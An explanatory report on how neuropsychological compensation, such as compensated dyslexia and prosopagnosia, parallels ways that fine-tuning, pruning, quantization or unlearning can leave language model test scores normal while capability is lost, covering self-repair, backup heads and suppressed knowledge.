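# How compensation can mask capability loss or damage in model evaluations

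## What compensation is and why a normal score can hide a loss

In psychology and neurology, compensation means keeping up performance by another route while the original deficit remains. A person whose injury or lifelong condition has weakened one ability can rely on others, sometimes well enough to score in the normal range on a test of the weak one. Tests of language models can hide losses too. Developers often change a model after its main training by training it further on narrower data, removing knowledge from it, or shrinking it so that it costs less to run. If its scores on standard tests hold steady, they tend to conclude that it has lost nothing important. They can be wrong, sometimes because the model is doing something similar to compensation and sometimes because of how the tests work.

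In this report, a model's capability is what it can do across the conditions in which people will use it, as distinct from its score on any one test. A masked loss is a loss of capability that the evaluation in use does not detect. The original and modified models are the model before and after the change.

### Compensation in people

Livingston and Happé (2017), in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, noted that researchers used the word "compensation" widely but had never agreed on what it meant. Under their working definition, a person compensates when their behavior looks better than their underlying deficit would predict, while the deficit persists in cognition or in the brain. If the deficit itself has gone, behavior and ability match again, and this is called remission.

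One illustration of compensation shows weights hanging from balloons. The weight is the deficit, the balloon is the compensation, and the height at which they float is the performance an observer sees. A heavy weight under a large balloon can float at the same height as a light weight under a small one, so a purely behavioral test cannot measure compensation. Evaluators have to measure the deficit separately, using a task where the compensating method does not help.

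Livingston and Happé use dyslexia as their model case because psychologists can do that weighing. Most people with dyslexia have trouble with phonological processing, which means handling speech sounds and matching them to letters. Some of them read normally by adulthood, and researchers call them compensated dyslexics. Livingston and Happé consider three explanations: the phonological deficit went away, it was only a delay, or these readers reach the meaning of a text in some way that bypasses phonology. The evidence counts against the first two, because sensitive tasks such as rapid picture naming still expose the deficit in highly compensated readers, and their reading slows markedly under time pressure.

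The gap between the two kinds of measurement can be large. *Text Reading Fluency and Text Reading Comprehension* (Brèthes, Cavalli and colleagues, 2022) compared 53 French university students with dyslexia and 60 without, matched for age, education, vocabulary and non-verbal reasoning. On an untimed comprehension test built from newspaper articles, the students with dyslexia did slightly better, scoring 23.2 against 20.8. On a timed test of reading a text aloud, they scored 143 against 198. On made-up words, where memory and meaning don't help and the reader has to convert letters to sounds, they scored 76 against 137. They also scored lower, 119 against 172, on the Alouette, a reading test that uses real words in grammatical but meaningless sentences to remove the context a weak reader can guess from. The comprehension test alone would not have revealed a reading problem.

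University students are a selected group, and dyslexic adults in general compensate only partially. A meta-analysis that Brèthes and colleagues cite puts the average deficit at about 0.7 standard deviations in comprehension and about 2 in reading made-up words. But the pattern also appears in other samples. *Phonological difficulties in high-functioning dyslexics* (Gallagher, Laxon and colleagues, 1996) tested well-compensated 18-year-olds. A sizeable subgroup matched controls on recognizing words, but the dyslexic group was still less accurate on made-up words and slower at naming digits. *Deficits in Phonology but Not Dyslexic?* (Stothard, Snowling and Hulme) followed a child, LF, for 40 months. LF read and spelled normally throughout but had a serious phonological weakness that showed in made-up words.

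It is less certain how these readers compensate than that their deficit persists. They may use methods such as visual imagery, sentence context and comparing unfamiliar words with familiar ones that have similar spellings. Brain imaging is consistent with their reading in a different way, since compensated readers tend to show less activity in areas tied to phonology and more in others.

Livingston and Happé warn against applying a notion of compensation based on adults with brain injuries directly to people whose brains developed differently from the start. A modified language model is closer to the injured adult, since it was intact before someone changed it. Its evaluator can usually run the original model on the same tests, while few clinicians have a comparable baseline from before the injury.

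### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each list as a running sum. A layer contains attention heads, small units that gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the sum. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the end,

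logits = (x + all attention-head outputs + all feed-forward outputs) × W

where x is the starting list for the current token and W is the final matrix. A standard function converts the logits into probabilities, the model puts out one token, and the process starts again with that token added to the text.

Researchers often study this with a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads attend to her name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit, while others lower it slightly. The result depends on whether the final logit for "Mary" is higher than the one for "John".

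Because contributions add up, a gain in one place can hide a loss in another. A model that always outputs the top-scoring token will also print "Mary" whether that token's logit leads by four or by a tenth, so damage can remove most of the lead without changing the output.

### What the four modifications change

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what every head and block computes. Each of the four common modifications changes the weights differently.

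Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, and it can change any weight. *TuCo* (2025), which presents a way to measure fine-tuning's effect, describes it in idealized form as a contribution added at each layer while the original computation continues. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behavior, often through another training run that penalizes the unwanted answers.

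Pruning removes weights, attention heads or whole layers to make a model smaller. In a common recipe, an algorithm sets half the weights in the main matrices to zero, choosing them so that each layer's output on a sample of text changes as little as possible. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this recipe to six open models in *ACE-Compression*. After pruning, a short run of repair training, which papers call "healing", may follow to restore lost performance. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them at lower precision, typically 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves sixteen possible levels for each number. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, quantization generally did less harm than pruning.

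For short answers, which capabilities a model loses first seems to depend less on the compression method than one might expect. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, some random and some standard compression methods, and scored them on 16 tasks. Within a model, the order in which tasks failed under random damage correlated at a median of 0.875 with the order under pruning and quantization. The order did not hold for long answers, and under one popular quantization method it did not carry over from one model to another.

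Psychologists use "compensation" to mean something a damaged system does with what it has left, but compression engineers use it to mean a repair they make deliberately. In *GRAIL* (2026), for instance, it is a step that adjusts a network after compression to recover accuracy.

### Six ways a score can stay normal

Suppose one of these modifications has done damage and the score has barely moved. The model may be doing the task by another route, which is compensation proper. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude, the company's model, adds 36 and 59: one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit. A model that lost the last-digit path could in principle still reach 95 by writing the sum out column by column, for the same score and a longer answer. (Anthropic studied an undamaged model.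 The finding makes such a switch plausible and does not show one happening.)

The rest of the network may also offset the damage within the same computation, without retraining or any visible change of method. This is called self-repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) crudely quantized ten attention heads in a small model. The heads' own contribution to the right answer fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. Whether the network is really responding to the damage is open to dispute, because *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces some of the effect to counterweights already active in the undamaged model.

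A test format can also give a model help, called answer support. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, asked a model when the Azores were discovered, and it answered "Around 1427". After pruning, it answered "the 15th century", which was vaguer but not false, and was counted as a miss. The pruned model still picked the right date from a list.

Gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Gupta and colleagues cite Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found that compressed models kept a similar accuracy while individual answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If a model loses 40 correct answers on a 1,000-question test and gains 38 new ones, its accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points.

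Guessing also raises scores. Wang and Bagci note that chance alone usually yields 25 to 50% on multiple-choice tests. A model that scored 30% on a four-option test and then lost all its knowledge of the subject would fall only to 25%, a drop that many evaluators would dismiss.

Finally, the test may not measure the ability that was lost. Wen and colleagues pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and had it answer questions without answer options. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, so an English test would have shown almost no loss. Tests can also miss losses unrelated to language. Ning and colleagues found that broad academic knowledge usually survived compression better than knowledge of particular characters and roles, and Gupta and colleagues note that other researchers have found hidden losses in areas including long documents and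 rare examples.

Only another route and self-repair are compensation in the strict sense, because in them something inside the model makes up for the damage. With answer support, offsetting gains, guessing and gaps in coverage, the model has got worse but the score doesn't show it. An evaluator has to rule out all six before taking a steady score as a sign that the model has lost nothing. Several can also occur together, as when a multiple-choice test in English supplies the answer, rewards guesses and misses damage in another language.

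Compensation does not always mask a loss. Livingston and Happé distinguish shallow from deep compensation. They compare the shallow kind to a blind person's white stick, which prevents collisions but does little else. They compare the deep kind to echolocation, which builds up a rich sense of the surrounding space, and that is most of what sight is for. They predict that shallow compensation breaks down in new situations and under stress, and that deep compensation should hold up better, though it may be slower. Their hypothesis is about people, but the distinction also applies to models. If a modified model's substitute route works in every condition its users will meet, the model has kept the capability by a different means. The loss is masked when the route works on the test but fails in use.

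### Recovery, spare capacity and suppression

Three other situations are easy to confuse with masked loss, and each calls for a different verdict.

A score can return to normal through true recovery, in which the damaged capability itself comes back. Repair training can plausibly do this. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) examined a short round of adjustment training on general web text after compression, and found that it could restore useful behavior, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, along with hazardous knowledge and stereotyped associations. The training wasn't meant to restore the last two, so the result looks more like a partial return of the old model than practice for a test. Still, we can't tell recovery from a good substitute by the restored score alone. In people, Livingston and Happé expect someone whose deficit has truly resolved to do no worse than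 others when a second task competes for attention.

A score often stays normal after a modification because the model had spare capacity. Some of what a modification removes was never needed for the task. An answer can also survive without any compensation if the original model favored it over the alternatives by a wide enough margin to absorb the damage. Wang and Bagci measured that margin in intact models as the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong one, and it accounted for a median of 63% of the variation in how soon tasks failed. However, one model's results don't justify assuming that another has spare capacity. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) compares twelve models. Under light pruning, question answering was the least damaged capability in the Qwen3 family and sometimes improved, but in the Gemma 3 family the mildest pruning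 damaged it more than any other capability.

In the remaining case, a capability looks lost but is only suppressed, meaning that the model no longer shows it in ordinary use but still holds it in its weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, they took the model at various stages of this fine-tuning, briefly retrained it on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts would have scored near zero on that half, but this one scored close to 100% when taken from early in the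 fine-tuning and 96% when taken from the end.

When knowledge is suppressed but still present in a model, a collapsed score can mislead developers. After fine-tuning, they can mistake suppression for the loss of knowledge that a little training would restore, although users still get wrong answers in the meantime. After unlearning, the same collapse wrongly reassures developers that the knowledge they meant to remove is gone.

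Hiding and erasing can also happen in a single training run. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on new facts only. Its recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly returned without further training on them, and then declined slowly and permanently. They trace the collapse to a shift that moved the internal representations of the old facts in the same direction, which made the facts inaccessible but left the arrangement of the representations mostly intact. The later decline came from small changes to the representations of individual facts, which accumulated. When they changed only how the new facts overlapped with the old ones, the collapse and recovery disappeared, and the model forgot steadily from the start.

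## How clinicians exposed deficits that standard tests missed

Clinicians have four main ways of catching a deficit that a standard test has missed. They take away the cue the patient relies on and time the answer, add a second task, briefly put the brain under general strain, or look at how the patient copes outside the test room. Each method works only if the patient's way of compensating needs something that the normal route doesn't, such as extra time or undivided attention. When the clinician takes that away, a compensating patient's performance should drop more than a healthy person's.

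### Removing the cue and timing the answer

The fullest evidence comes from face recognition. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have severe trouble recognizing others by their faces, although they may see everything else well. Some acquire it through brain damage. Others have the developmental form, which is present from early life without injury and affects roughly 2 to 3% of people.

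For decades, clinicians tested for impaired face recognition with the Benton Facial Recognition Test, which dates from 1968. The patient sees a photograph of a stranger above six other photographs and picks out the same person. Six easy trials have one match each, and sixteen harder trials have three, with the head turned or the lighting changed. A perfect score is 54, and guessing earns about 25. The original test has no time limit and all the photographs stay in view, so a patient can compare individual features, such as the eyebrows, one at a time.

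*An Update of the Benton Facial Recognition Test* (Murray, Bennetts and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Duchaine and Weidenfeld (2003) covered the inner features of the test's faces. Most typical people still scored in the normal range by using the hairline and eyebrows. Duchaine and Nakayama (2004) gave the unaltered test to 11 people with developmental prosopagnosia, and 7 scored in the normal range. *Comparing the sensitivity of face matching assessments to detect face perception impairments* (Mishra, Fry and colleagues, 2021) puts that number at 9 and cites a later study in which 18 of 23 did. The experiment with covered faces is stronger evidence against the test, because if healthy people can pass without seeing most of the face, a normal score is weak evidence of normal face perception in anyone.

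*The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* (Jansari, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes DY, a sales executive whose test score masked his difficulty recognizing faces. After a bleed in the back right part of his brain in 2001, he did not recognize his wife or grandchildren in the hospital. He scored 41 on the Benton Facial Recognition Test, just within normal limits, but the researchers also timed him, and he took 12 minutes, talking himself through one feature after another. Healthy people aged 40 to 60 took about 4 minutes on average on a later computer version, according to Murray and colleagues. The comparison is rough because DY was a little older and the two versions differ, but the gap is large.

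DY's mistakes also showed how he identified people. When he was shown a photograph of Jansari, his neuropsychologist, he said it was the pop star George Michael because of the goatee, skin tone and gold earring. He later learned to associate the goatee with Jansari, and said he would no longer "recognize" him if Jansari shaved it off.

To confirm that DY was working from separate features, the researchers tested him on Mooney faces, which are images in pure black and white with no clear eyes, nose or mouth, so viewers can only recognise the face as a whole. DY had to judge whether each of 160 images showed a face. He got 127 right, against an average of 146 for controls, and took 1.3 seconds per image against their 0.9. The researchers also showed him photographs of faces upside down. This makes it hard for anyone to take in the whole face, so healthy people have to rely on features too,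 and DY was as fast and accurate as they were. A patient who was simply slow, tired or short-sighted should have done badly on both tasks, but DY did badly only on the Mooney faces, where he could not use his substitute method.

Stollhoff, Jost and colleagues (2010), in *The Early Time Course of Compensatory Face Processing in Congenital Prosopagnosia*, tested the same idea on 16 people with the developmental form of prosopagnosia, which they call congenital, and 36 controls of similar age. Participants learned four faces and then had to tell them apart from strangers' faces. With enough practice and unlimited viewing, the people with prosopagnosia were as accurate as the controls, but slower.

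The researchers then adjusted how long each person saw a face until that person was right 80% of the time. The median viewing time needed was 21 milliseconds for controls and 34 for people with prosopagnosia. No control needed more than 47 milliseconds, but one person with prosopagnosia needed 766. A deliberate eye movement takes around 200 milliseconds, so every control could do the task in a single glance, while some people with prosopagnosia apparently could not. When the researchers subtracted each person's viewing time from their response time, the groups no longer differed, so the extra time had gone into looking at the face rather than making the decision.

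In two further experiments, everyone saw the faces for the same fixed times, from 50 to 750 milliseconds. The people with prosopagnosia were no slower than controls, but they were less accurate at every duration. Stollhoff and colleagues take the gap at 50 milliseconds as a sign that people with prosopagnosia process faces differently from the start. That inference is less secure than the result, since a slower version of the normal process would also be less accurate at 50 milliseconds. But the experiments do show that the same deficit appeared in the time taken when viewing time was unrestricted and in the errors when it was fixed.

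The researchers used sneaker recognition as a control task. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, response time or the viewing time they needed, so the people with prosopagnosia were not slow at looking at things in general. Four of the 16 did seem to have some trouble with objects, however. The experiments with fixed viewing times used only faces, so they lacked this control. The researchers diagnosed prosopagnosia by interview, partly by looking for slow recognition and compensatory strategies. Selecting participants this way made some slowness likely, but not the errors under short viewing.

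One participant, FP, recognized one of the four faces by a small mole on the left side of the neck. Whatever the angle, FP succeeded when the head was turned so that the mole stayed visible and failed when it was turned the other way. FP would have appeared to remember that face well on a test that used only frontal photographs.

#### Keeping the test and changing its conditions

Despite findings like these, Rossion and Michel (2018) kept the Benton test in *Normative accuracy and response time data for the computerized Benton Facial Recognition*. One of the test's strengths is that each trial has a fixed number of matches, so a patient can't raise the score by favouring one answer. In tests that ask whether two photographs show the same person, people with prosopagnosia have tended to answer "different", which inflates their scores on the pairs that do differ. Rossion and Michel computerized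 the test, told people to respond as quickly and accurately as possible, and recorded the time. Their 307 young adults got 81 to 83% right and took 3 minutes on average. Rossion and Michel urged researchers to consider the time alongside the score.

Mishra and colleagues compared this version with three other face-matching tests in 30 people with developmental prosopagnosia and 30 controls. Its accuracy score separated the groups best. People with prosopagnosia averaged 39.7 points and controls 45.3, a difference of 1.42 standard deviations, compared with 1.08 for the next best test and 0.5 for the weakest. The recorded time hardly separated the groups. People with prosopagnosia took 244 seconds and controls 214, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and only one person with prosopagnosia was more than two standard deviations slower than the average control.

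Timing improved the Benton test, but mostly because people were told to hurry. People with unlimited time can compare features until they are sure, which takes them longer. When pressed to be quick, they seem to check less and make more mistakes. Mishra and colleagues note that typical people also score lower on the speeded version, by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which fits this explanation. An examiner who records only accuracy or only response time has to know in advance which of them will show the deficit.

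Murray and colleagues used the first remedy, removing the cue. The original test's photographs of each person look as if they come from one session with one camera, so a patient can match skin tone, hairline or even picture quality. The researchers replaced them with photographs taken on different days, often with different cameras. They gave both versions of the test to 32 people with developmental prosopagnosia and 218 controls of similar age. The people with prosopagnosia scored 8 percentage points below the controls on the old photographs and 11.5 points below on the new ones.

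One man's results in their study show how the two remedies work together. On the old photographs his accuracy was well within the normal range, so that score alone would have missed his deficit, but he took 4.3 standard deviations longer than the average control. On the new photographs he was again very slow, and his accuracy also fell below the cutoff.

However, making a test harder does not always help. In *Accurate but inefficient*, Fysh and Ramon (2021) studied PS, a woman with severe prosopagnosia from a brain injury in 1992. They gave her four tests in which people decide, with unlimited viewing time, whether two faces match. She could reach normal accuracy on all four. When the researchers combined accuracy with speed, only one test detected her deficit.

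The researchers had also given PS two very difficult tasks. In one, people match photographs taken 25 years apart, and typical people get fewer than 4 out of 10. PS got 2, which is within the normal range because normal scores are so low. In the other, people sort 40 photographs into piles by identity without knowing how many individuals there are. PS did about as well as controls. Then the researchers told everyone that the photographs showed only two people. The controls improved a lot and PS hardly did. Her deficit showed when the task became easier, because using the hint required intact face perception. When healthy people do badly on a test, even a severe loss can't lower the score much.

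### Adding a second task

Damage to the right side of the brain often leaves stroke patients unaware of things on their left, a condition called neglect. The usual tests are done with pencil and paper, such as crossing out every target scattered over a sheet. A patient who has learned to search the left side on purpose can find them all, because the sheet stays still and nothing else competes for attention.

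Bonato and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-based attention-demanding testing unveils severe neglect in apparently intact patients*, tested ten stroke patients who had passed paper tests for neglect. Targets appeared briefly on a screen, and the patients said where they had seen them. They missed about 40% of the targets on the affected side when this was their only task, and about 70% when they also had to deal with other sights or sounds.

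These figures reflect two separate effects. The patients already missed 40% without a second task, so replacing the sheet of paper with a brief flash exposed a good part of the deficit by itself. The flash prevented them from searching slowly, much as short viewing times did for faces. The second task then added about 30 percentage points. A clinician who went straight from the paper test to the double task would have attributed the whole increase to divided attention.

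Almost everyone performs worse when doing two things at once, so a drop under a second task is not enough to diagnose a deficit. Neglect provides an unusually good control because it affects one side more than the other. General overload should make the patient miss targets on both sides. If the patient mostly misses targets on the side opposite the brain damage, overload alone can't explain the misses.

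It is less clear what the second task interfered with. The natural reading is that these patients passed the paper tests by deliberately directing their attention, and the second task used up the attention they needed for this. But neglect is itself a disorder of attention, so the second task may have worsened the original deficit directly, without affecting any compensating strategy. On either reading the patients had not recovered, which is what a clinician most needs to know before, for example, advising someone about driving. The result is weaker evidence of how they had passed the paper tests.

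### Straining the whole brain for a few minutes

The first two procedures require some idea of how the patient is compensating, because the clinician has to know which cue to remove or what kind of second task would interfere. A sedative can strain the whole system even if the clinician doesn't know how the patient is compensating.

In *Reemergence of Stroke Deficits With Midazolam Challenge*, Lazar and colleagues (2002) gave light doses of midazolam to eight patients who had recovered well from a stroke. Midazolam is a short-acting sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical messenger. The patients' old deficits briefly returned.

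The deficits that appeared were the patients' old ones. This is striking because light sedation makes a healthy person drowsy and slow, but not weak in only one arm. Still, an experiment with one drug leaves several explanations open. Any drug that clouds the mind might bring out the weakest function, as tiredness does. The patients or examiners might also have expected the old symptoms to return, which could have biased the scores.

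In a later blinded experiment, reported in *GABAergic but not anti-cholinergic agents re-induce clinical deficits after stroke* (2010), Lazar and colleagues gave 12 patients midazolam and scopolamine on separate occasions. Scopolamine blocks a different chemical messenger, acetylcholine, and can also cause drowsiness and impair memory and attention. Only midazolam brought the old deficits back.

The control drug let the researchers distinguish general impairment from loss of the recovered function. If scopolamine had produced the same relapse, they could have concluded only that recovered patients are fragile. It didn't, so general mental clouding and expectation are both poor explanations. This argument depends on the two doses being about equally strong, because a weak dose of scopolamine would also have left the patients' recovery intact.

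The experiment still does not establish compensation in the strict sense. The patients may have recovered by using other parts of the brain, which midazolam then disrupted. Or the surviving tissue around the injury may have resumed its old function with so little spare capacity that a small amount of extra inhibition stopped it. Either would produce the same relapse. The relapse shows that the patients' recovery was less secure than a normal examination suggested, but a clinician would need other methods to find out why.

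### Asking about effort and watching everyday life

A patient who compensates usually knows that something is difficult. DY, for example, could have told an examiner a lot about his difficulty. When he goes out with his wife, he memorizes what she is wearing so that he can find her in a crowd. When he expects to meet someone somewhere, he recognizes them fairly well by voice and clothing. Once, after the couple had split up while shopping, his wife walked towards him and waited for him to greet her, but he walked straight past.

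Research on autism has made more use of such accounts than most fields, because many autistic people work hard to appear socially at ease. In *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2019) separately measured how well autistic adolescents did on a task that requires working out what others are thinking and how they came across in a social interaction. Some did poorly on the task but came across well. Compared with those who did poorly on both, these adolescents tended to have higher intelligence scores. They also reported more anxiety, so coming across well seems to have put a strain on them that an observer would not have seen.

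In *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019) collected written accounts of compensation from 136 adults, 58 of whom had an autism diagnosis. Many described rules and routines for getting through conversations, such as planning what to say in advance. They said these strategies helped them make friends and keep jobs but were exhausting, and some thought that looking normal had delayed their diagnosis. People who volunteer for such a study are likely to be aware of their own strategies and able to describe them, so we can't infer from the study how common compensation is. But the accounts suggest that clinicians could ask anyone with a surprisingly good score how they achieved it and how tiring it was.

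Self-reports can also show that a test is missing people. Lowes, Hancock and Bobak (2024), in *A new way of classifying developmental prosopagnosia*, cite a study of 165 adults who reported severe problems with faces in daily life. About 62% did not meet the usual standard for diagnosis, a clearly low score on at least two of three tests. Most of these adults may have been mistaken about themselves, or the tests may have been too easy to pass without normal face recognition. Stollhoff and colleagues take the second view. They would still diagnose prosopagnosia in someone with all the everyday symptoms and a normal score, because the score does not show that the person can recognize people in real situations as quickly as politeness requires. The problem is that no test result could then count against the diagnosis. A report of difficulty is a good reason to test further, under conditions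 closer to the ones the person complains about.

Some patients don't notice their difficulty, so a clinician has to watch them. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people with injuries to the front of the brain whose daily lives were disorganized. All three still did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of tests designed to detect frontal lobe damage.

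Shallice and Burgess gave the three patients two sets of simple, open-ended tasks. One set took place at a desk. The other was a list of errands in a shopping street, such as buying particular items and finding information, with a few rules about spending and entering shops. No single errand was hard, but the patients had to decide what to do first, keep the rules in mind and move on at the right time. All three had severe difficulties, typically spending too long on one task and neglecting others. The researchers could rule out poor memory and lack of motivation as the cause.

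In a standard test, the examiner does much of this organizing by presenting one problem at a time, saying when to begin and signaling when to move on. This is harmless for most patients, but it gave these three the organization they could no longer provide themselves. Unlike DY, they hadn't found a way around the test, and they may not have been compensating at all. The procedure that exposed them still worked on the same principle as covering a hairline, because it removed help that the test had provided by accident.

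### Small samples, selected patients and slow people

The clinical evidence is strong that masking happens, but it gives little indication of how often. Researchers studied two single patients, DY and PS, because their cases were so clear. The experiments on neglect and sedation involved ten, eight and twelve people, and Shallice and Burgess studied three.

The larger studies have a different weakness. Mishra and colleagues admitted people to the prosopagnosia group only if they reported lifelong problems recognizing faces and scored badly on tests of face memory, and they kept people who reported such problems out of the control group. This leaves out everyone in between, the cases clinicians find difficult. Lowes and colleagues object that excluding low scorers from control groups, as many studies do, makes the two groups look more distinct than they are.

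At its best cutoff, the speeded Benton test correctly identified 90% of the prosopagnosia group and 73% of the controls. Mishra and colleagues warn against applying those rates to the general population. If a program screened 1,000 people, about 25 would have developmental prosopagnosia. Even if those rates held, the test would identify 22 or 23 of them and wrongly flag about 260 others.

Timing can also mislead, because people are slow for many reasons. In *Not So Fast! Response Times in the Computerized Benton Face Recognition Test*, DeGutis, Li and colleagues gave the speeded test to 62 controls and 36 people with developmental prosopagnosia. Among the controls, accuracy correlated at 0.54 with combined performance on two other face recognition tests, while completion time was essentially uncorrelated with it (-0.05). Completion time also did not separate people with prosopagnosia from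 controls, and combining it with accuracy worked no better than using accuracy alone. One of the slowest people in the study was a healthy control with well above average accuracy, who was probably just being careful.

Murray and colleagues found nearly the opposite. People with prosopagnosia took 341 seconds on the computer version, and controls took 248. Across the old and new photographs, 9 of the 32 people with prosopagnosia stood out only for their time, 5 only for their accuracy, and 3 for both. The other 15 stood out for neither, perhaps because their problem lies in remembering faces and not in perceiving them. The two studies may disagree because their instructions differed. DeGutis and colleagues told participants on screen to be quick as well as accurate, while Murray and colleagues' instructions, as they describe them, mentioned only that the computer was recording response times.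 Murray and colleagues' participants were also older and took the test online. If the instructions are the reason, response time is informative mainly when people feel free to work slowly, as DY did when he took 12 minutes.

Age alone could produce a false diagnosis. Murray and colleagues found that healthy people aged 40 to 60 were as accurate as younger adults but took 248 seconds, compared with 168 for the younger group. A clinician who calculated the study's cutoff from the younger group's times would classify anyone slower than 287 seconds as impaired, possibly including about a third of healthy middle-aged people. Even with age-appropriate norms, combining accuracy and time wrongly flagged 12 to 14% of controls.

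Counting slow responses as well as errors can also change what researchers believe about a condition. DeGutis and colleagues discuss a large review of whether people with developmental prosopagnosia have trouble recognizing objects as well as faces. Judged by accuracy alone, 22% did. Among the cases with both accuracy and response-time data, 67% did if either poor accuracy or slow responses counted. However, most of the tasks were not designed to measure speed, and nobody had checked that slowness on them reflected poor object recognition.

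Lowes and colleagues make the best case for using time anyway. They scored 24 people who reported severe face recognition problems, and 110 controls, by subtracting standardized response time from standardized accuracy. Someone 1.2 standard deviations below average in accuracy and 1 standard deviation slower than average gets -2.2, while someone equally inaccurate but 1.2 standard deviations faster than average gets 0. Five of the 24 had a major impairment by accuracy alone, and 15 did by the combined measure. However, the measure was unplanned, and they added it after noticing that the same 24 people also worked more slowly and carefully on a reasoning test without faces. Some of their slowness with faces may therefore have been caution, which the combined measure would count as impairment. To separate the two, a clinician needs to measure how much the person slows down on an equally difficult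 task without faces, as Stollhoff and colleagues did with the sneakers.

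## How a damaged network makes up for its damage

Researchers can switch off a chosen part of a language model and record what every other part then does, whereas a clinician can usually only infer how a patient compensates. Through this method, called ablation, they discovered self-repair, in which the remaining parts compensate for the one that was switched off. The model can do this without being trained to repair itself and without writing a longer answer.

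### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair by accident. They were studying how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink. They measured the model's lead, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the lead averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Three heads near the end of the network, which they called name movers, did most of the last step by attending to the right name and copying it to the output.

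To check whether they had missed any heads of this kind, Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads were now supplying the name. They called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names about equally, and two had mostly copied the wrong one.

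One guess was that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect* by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

Researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of an entire attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the drop in that logit. The replacement can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output, so without compensation the drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution. For most prompts and layers, it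 was smaller.

Two changes partly made up for the damage. A later attention layer contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

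This ability is odd because a network never loses a layer in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by chance, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they don't test this.

### Suppression, rescaling and neurons that stop erasing

A network can contain parts that lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one such head in GPT-2 small does. Given "All's fair in love and", early layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction. On ordinary text this improves the model's predictions. In the sentence about Mary and John, however, the right answer is itself a copied word, so the head lowers its logit.

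If researchers switch off the name movers, the head has less copying to suppress, so it lowers the logit for "Mary" by less. This head and another like it accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in the task. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

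These studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the repair could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, in which case removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

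Part of this repair comes from simple arithmetic. Just before the final matrix, the model divides its running sum by a number proportional to the sum's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

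Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling has offset more than half of the loss, although no other part of the network has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they consider this figure rough, and they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100% to get it.

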